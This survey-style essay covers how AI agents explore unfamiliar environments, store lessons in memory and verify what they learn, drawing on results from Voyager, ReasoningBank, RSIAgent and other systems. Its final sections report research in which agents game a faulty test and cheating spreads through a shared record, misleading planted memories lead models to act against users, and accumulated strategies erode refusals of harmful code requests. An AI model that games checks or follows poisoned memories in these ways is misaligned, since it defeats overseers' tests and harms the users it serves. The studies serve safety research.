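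A case in AlienLogic shows how a later discovery can replace correct knowledge. After one round, Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly declined to prove a theorem because the proof would have to cite a premise twice. It then came to believe that copying the premise onto a new line would avoid this restriction. This works for a simple statement such as "p" but not for "p and not p", and the model got the theorem wrong from then on. Its overall accuracy fell from 61.4% to 54.3% in that round. It needed to test the trick on both kinds of premise before relying on it everywhere.

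Saving each version of the agent's knowledge and going back to the best one would limit such losses. But the agent doesn't see its test scores, so it needs another way to compare versions. It could predict the result of each new program before running it. As with the drone's 30 safe flights, a long streak of correct predictions would leave some doubt, but it would be a reasonable signal to stop exploring if the programs resembled those the agent would later have to write. For example, programs without functions would not have exposed the mistake in Kimi K3's run 2, however many the agent ran.

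An agent may keep searching even when it recognizes that the search isn't helping. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents a search tool that had stopped returning anything relevant. The models whose judgments they recorded called its results useless at least 97% of the time, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

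Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly. Telling smaller models their budget made them answer at the deadline, and doubling the budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Witness similarly instructs agents to stop exploring once they have used 95% of their budget. With 300 actions per level, this leaves 15 for using what they have learned, whether they understood the rules after 20 actions or still don't understand them. In the search experiments, every model based its stopping on the evidence only when the harness enforced the rule.

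### Three runs and no noise

Three runs per system are too few to measure reliability. Kimi K3's AlienCode runs ended between 5.7% and 79.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's between 6.2% and 79.0%. If a system has an even chance of a good run, its best of three will look good 87.5% of the time, although half of its runs fail. Ranking systems by average instead of by best run moves Kimi K3 from joint third to seventh and Qwen3.8-Max from sixth to third. The correlation between the rankings in the two worlds is only 0.35, so success in one is also a weak predictor of success in the other.

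Both worlds are as deterministic and forgiving as the ARC-AGI-3 games. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) instead tested agents in simulated systems with noisy measurements and a price for each experiment. In one system, two animal populations compete for food that the agent can't observe directly. The agent has to propose equations, and a separate program fits the numbers in them. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 systems, and the next-best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.

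In 55% of the failures, the agent had collected enough data. When the researchers fitted the correct equations to the same experiments, the result passed their hidden tests. More exploration alone wouldn't have fixed these cases, because the agent had drawn the wrong conclusions from adequate evidence.

Verification is also harder in such a world because, with noise, even a correct model doesn't match the data exactly. Agents tended to keep the equations that best fitted their existing data. In one case, DeepSeek's final model had 76% less error than its first on the data DeepSeek had collected, but its predictions diverged when the populations started at higher levels. Holding back a few experiments to test predictions could expose some of these mistakes, but would leave the agent less data for finding the equations.

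## Voyager and other agents that store what they learn

In ExplorationBench, each system lost its discoveries when its run ended. An agent that works for months can save its discoveries and reuse them on later tasks. Saving also makes false acceptance more serious, because one wrong rule can cause errors in every later task that resembles the one it came from.

### Voyager's library of programs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, introduced an early agent of this kind. Voyager plays Minecraft, an open-ended game in which players gather materials and turn them into better tools. It stores its skills as short programs, such as one that makes a stone shovel, and works in a loop:

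1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings, possessions and past results.
2. The harness retrieves the five stored skills that best match the task, and GPT-4 writes a program that can use them.
3. The harness runs the program and returns any error messages and feedback from the game, such as a list of missing materials.
4. A second instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic. It checks the agent's situation against the task, decides whether the program succeeded and, if not, suggests a correction.
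5. If the program succeeded, the harness adds it to the library. If not, GPT-4 revises it, and after four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison. Without the critic, it found 73% fewer. But the critic also tells the agent when to move on and how to fix a failed program, so this result doesn't show how much harm comes from storing unchecked programs in the library. To measure that, the researchers would have to keep the critic but store every program, whether or not it passed the critic's check.

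The library was useful. In a new world, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three runs, after an average of 19 rounds. Without the library, it succeeded in two of the three runs, after an average of 36 rounds.

One success is a weak test of a program whose results vary. If GPT-4 writes four versions that each work 30% of the time, there is a 76% chance that at least one will pass, and the library will then contain a skill that usually fails. The critic also wrongly rejected some successes, for example when it didn't recognize spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Neither error does much damage in Minecraft, where the agent can try again.

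### Lessons from self-judged attempts

Voyager's models are long out of date, and many tasks don't reduce to a reusable program. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that stores short written lessons instead. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded, without seeing the right answer. The agent then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. The harness adds all of these lessons to the store without testing them, and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task.

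Even so, they helped. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 40.5% to 48.8% and that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9%. On the shopping tasks, learning from failures as well as successes raised Flash's rate from 46.5% to 49.7%, but that is only about six more tasks and could be chance. Making five attempts at each task and comparing them before writing the lessons raised the rate for a single attempt to 53.0%.

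The judge labelled only 72.7% of the attempts correctly. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies from 70% to 90%, success rates hardly changed, though perfect labels gave the best result. But their simulated judges made mistakes at random, and a real judge's mistakes may follow a pattern, like those of the faulty checkers in training. If a judge always accepts an order with the wrong delivery address, the agent will keep storing the same bad advice.

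### RSIAgent practices first, then freezes its memory

Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026) put much more effort into checking in *RSIAgent*. Their system uses unfamiliar software for tasks such as editing a video or repairing a spreadsheet. Before the final attempt, a curriculum agent sets practice tasks, an actor attempts them by writing programs, and a verifier inspects the results. The verifier sees the task and the state of the computer, but not the actor's reasoning or memory, so a mistaken account from the actor can't mislead it. The two also use different models, GLM-5.3 for the actor and Kimi K3 for the verifier.

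Practice begins with about eight varied tasks, run up to four at a time, followed by harder ones in sequence. The verifier passes or fails each practice task. On the target task, it can also answer "unverified" if the evidence is inconclusive. The actor can then supply more evidence, but the system doesn't learn from a result that stays unverified. After each verdict, the actor updates the memory and looks for older entries that conflict with the new evidence. The harness freezes the memory before the final attempt, so a mistake in that attempt can't corrupt the memory, but any false rule already stored there remains.

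On 82 tasks from the benchmark OSWorld 2.0, memory raised the share with full credit from 37.8% to 42.7%, a gain of four tasks. On 67 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the share rose from 49.3% to 50.7%, a gain of one task. Average partial credit rose by 7.0 points on OSWorld 2.0 and by 1.1 points on Agents' Last Exam. Zhu and colleagues emphasize that these open models beat GPT-6 Astra on partial credit. But on Agents' Last Exam they already did so without the memory, and GPT-6 Astra still earned full credit on one more task than they did.

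The curriculum agent also knew the target task while choosing what to practice, and the actor could attempt the target several times without seeing its official score, so the gains don't show that the memory would help with a task the agents didn't know in advance. In a test on four tasks, broad practice alone averaged 65.5% partial credit, deep practice alone 56.5%, and both together 74.5%. On two of the tasks, deep practice alone did worse than no practice.

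The most instructive failures occurred when the actor filled in forms without all the information it needed. It sometimes entered a missing-data marker as a valid answer or treated the gap as a "no". The verifier passed work with these unsupported answers. The actor kept the faulty rules and followed them in later attempts without looking for the missing facts. The practice tasks never required the actor to find missing information, so they didn't expose the mistake.

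### Raw histories or extracted rules

An agent can also keep a full record of what happened instead of writing lessons. *Learn2Play Bench* compares this approach with four other kinds of memory in 20 text games with unfamiliar rules. In one game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. Agents play the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each. In half the games, details such as characters and layouts change between attempts while the rules stay the same.

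The raw-history method puts complete records of earlier attempts into the prompt. Reflexion adds written lessons after each attempt, and EvoTest rewrites both the agent's instructions and a program that tracks the state of the game. Agent Workflow Memory saves sequences of steps only from successful attempts.

In the table, 100 is a reference score at or near the best possible. "Peak" is the best score in a run, averaged over runs, and "mean" is the average score over all attempts. "Gain" is the difference in score between late and early attempts, and "slope" is the average improvement per attempt.

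| Memory | Kimi K3: peak | Mean | Gain | Slope | Opus 5: peak | Mean | Gain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw histories | 63.3 | 48.0 | 16.9 | 4.69 | 60.9 | 48.2 | 11.4 | 2.87 |
| EvoTest | 62.4 | 48.0 | 1.8 | 1.01 | 66.1 | 51.3 | 9.4 | 2.52 |
| Reflexion | 61.6 | 40.4 | 14.8 | 3.35 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 11.6 | 2.93 |
| ReasoningBank | 59.9 | 40.1 | 8.3 | 2.59 | 60.2 | 45.3 | 12.3 | 2.85 |
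| Agent Workflow Memory | 56.1 | 37.0 | 4.8 | 0.62 | 50.7 | 37.8 | 0.7 | 0.43 |
| None | 54.7 | 31.9 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 | −1.08 |

With Kimi K3, raw histories scored highest on all four measures, though they tied with EvoTest on the mean. With Claude Opus 5, EvoTest had the best peak and mean, ReasoningBank the largest gain, and Reflexion the steepest slope. When scores are averaged over these two models and GPT-5 Mini, raw histories led on every measure except the peak. Many of the differences are small, and each result comes from only three runs per game. The evidence shows that raw histories are hard to beat, but it doesn't show that extracting rules is a mistake. Agent Workflow Memory, the only method that ignores failures, did little better than no memory.

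A bad lesson can end exploration. In one run of GemForge, a game about combining ingredients into gems, an agent using EvoTest with Opus 5 fused jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its rewritten instructions then forbade fusing gems of the second or third tier. This ruled out many combinations it had never tried, including one that would have worked. Over five attempts, it scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 out of a possible 791.

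The failure was good evidence against the combination the agent had tried, but very weak evidence against the others. Once the agent followed the broader rule, it could no longer collect the evidence that would have refuted it, just as the greedy agent never returns to an arm after one bad result. A raw history would at least have shown that the agent had tried only one fusion. But the benchmark's designers acknowledge that one case can't show that extracting rules lowers scores in general, and EvoTest had the highest mean of the six methods with this model. A sensible compromise is to link each rule to the attempts it came from, so that the agent can reconsider it.

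What the agent could do during a game affected its score more than the form of its memory did. Opus 5's peak score was 66.1 with the best of the six methods, 74.5 with the coding harness OpenCode and 81.8 with Claude Code. OpenCode lets the model review earlier feedback, run calculations and revise its plan during a game, while the six methods follow fixed steps. With Kimi K3, OpenCode also used 56% fewer input tokens than raw histories did.

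Some agents remembered what had worked but not why. In Poisoner, a player serves dishes to a king with hidden tastes, and the menu changes each time. One GPT-5 Mini agent recorded a policy of always choosing the same menu position, although the king had both accepted and rejected dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes and worked out that sourness didn't matter, a finding it could apply to any menu. When details changed between attempts, Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell from 4.90 to 2.23, while Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51.

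The peak scores of the best human player in each game averaged 84.3, higher than any agent's. But each of these players was the best of 21 to 30 people, and the average over all players was 43.6. The behavior of the top three players is a more useful comparison. They repeated less of their previous attempt than agents with Opus 5 did. After a drop in score, they set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents.

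### Testing rules and discarding them

Extracted rules can be wrong, so an agent can test them and delete the ones that don't help. *When Rules Learn* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a search engine that finds Chinese court cases. A language model uses the rules to rewrite queries, for example by adding synonyms for legal terms. At each step, the agent writes a new rule, tests a combination of rules on 100 sample queries, or considers removing a rule.

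Removing a rule requires two votes. The agent first judges seven times whether any rule should go, and at least four answers must be yes. It then chooses which rule to remove, again seven times, and at least four choices must match. If each answer in the first vote had an independent 30% chance of being a mistaken yes, the vote would wrongly favor removal only 13% of the time. But all seven answers come from the same model looking at the same results, so they may share the same mistake. New rules also must not resemble deleted ones, so a wrongly deleted rule is hard to restore.

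After up to 500 steps, Tao and colleagues take the combination that scored best and test it on 700 new queries. With the largest model, the chosen rules found 61.6% of the relevant cases, averaged over five result-list lengths. Three rules written by experts found 60.5%, and combining the three rules that scored best individually found 60.9%. With the smaller models, the method did worse than this simple combination on the shortest lists. The experiments are easy to run because a program can score every search, but the benefit is small.

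Learned rules can also decide when to stop an agent that is failing. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, a program learns combinations of warning signs from past runs, such as "the agent has repeated an action and the tool has failed". No single warning stops a run. Each step multiplies a running score by

e^(λX) / (1 − p + p·e^λ),

where X is 1 if a warning occurs and 0 otherwise, p is the highest warning rate expected in a healthy run, and λ sets how strongly each warning counts.

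Suppose p is 20% and e^λ is 4. Each warning then multiplies the score by 2.5, and each quiet step multiplies it by 0.625. In a healthy run with warnings on 20% of steps, the average factor is 1, so the score doesn't tend to grow. If the program stops a run when the score reaches 20, the chance of stopping a healthy run is at most 1 in 20. Four warnings in a row would raise the score from 1 to 39 and stop the run. In practice the guarantee is looser because the program has to estimate the warning rate from past runs.

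On a coding benchmark, the monitor saved 34.5% of the tokens but also stopped 13.6% of the runs that didn't need stopping. The published percentages would fit a test of 120 runs with 22 successes, three of which the monitor cut short. If so, the error rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 22 runs. The lost successes could also outweigh the savings if each success is worth much more than the tokens saved.

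An agent can also store changes to its own program, as the Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, does. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. According to Zhu and colleagues, the Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests its changes on coding benchmarks.

A test is practical where nobody could write a proof, but it can accept useless changes. Suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks and a change makes no difference. The new version will still solve at least 35 of 100 test tasks 16% of the time. Among 20 useless changes tested independently, at least one will do that well 97% of the time. Retesting the best-scoring change on new tasks would catch most such flukes, but not a change that exploits a flaw shared by both sets of tests.

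### When useful lessons make an agent less safe

A lesson can also pass every test of usefulness and still make the agent less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B collect strategies from ordinary software tasks, then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests with an empty memory and 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent's weights hadn't changed, so something in the longer prompt must have caused the drop in refusals, though exactly what is unclear.

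In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for 50 rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, it refunded a customer whose request was unreasonable and received a high rating. It then associated refunds with high ratings and became much less safe. The refund had succeeded by the agent's own measure, so a more accurate check of the ratings wouldn't have rejected the lesson. The agent needed a separate check on whether the refund was justified.

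Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of past experiences in which such shortcuts had worked. In one case, a medical agent with a history of reassuring patients advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of these cases, but never did so without the memories. The researchers designed the memories to mislead, so the results show that the models are vulnerable but don't measure how often such failures happen in practice.

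Reusable tools have a similar problem. Eight models each built a tool for a harmless task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In about half of those, the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. Inspecting a tool before storing it can't prevent such misuse, so Shao and colleagues recommend a second inspection when the agent reuses it, though they didn't test this.

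Instructing the coding agent to treat memories as references and decide independently raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% and reduced unsafe behavior in the misleading cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. That is a worthwhile gain for one sentence in a prompt, but most of the unsafe behavior remained.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

When several agents share a record of their work, one agent's bad solution can influence all the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so a correct program always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass that test, and to report the task if it was impossible.

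When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose shared record labeled each submission accepted or rejected, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

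An accepted cheat showed agents how to pass and suggested that passing this way was allowed, and both influenced them. Vaid separated the two by changing only the label. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the working example.

An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Rejecting a solution isn't enough if other agents can still read the code. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting it would stop the cheating from spreading.

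Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, compared with 82% if it was labeled "accepted". Accepting work only after it passes hidden tests would therefore catch more cheats and give honest agents time to object.

Agents also carried the habit over to new problems. When they continued in the same conversation to a second problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat in the first record cheated, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on much less of the habit than the full conversation did. A complete history can help an agent correct a wrong rule, as it might have in GemForge, but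 it can also preserve a working cheat that a summary would leave out.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbors. On one of the two problems used, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task.
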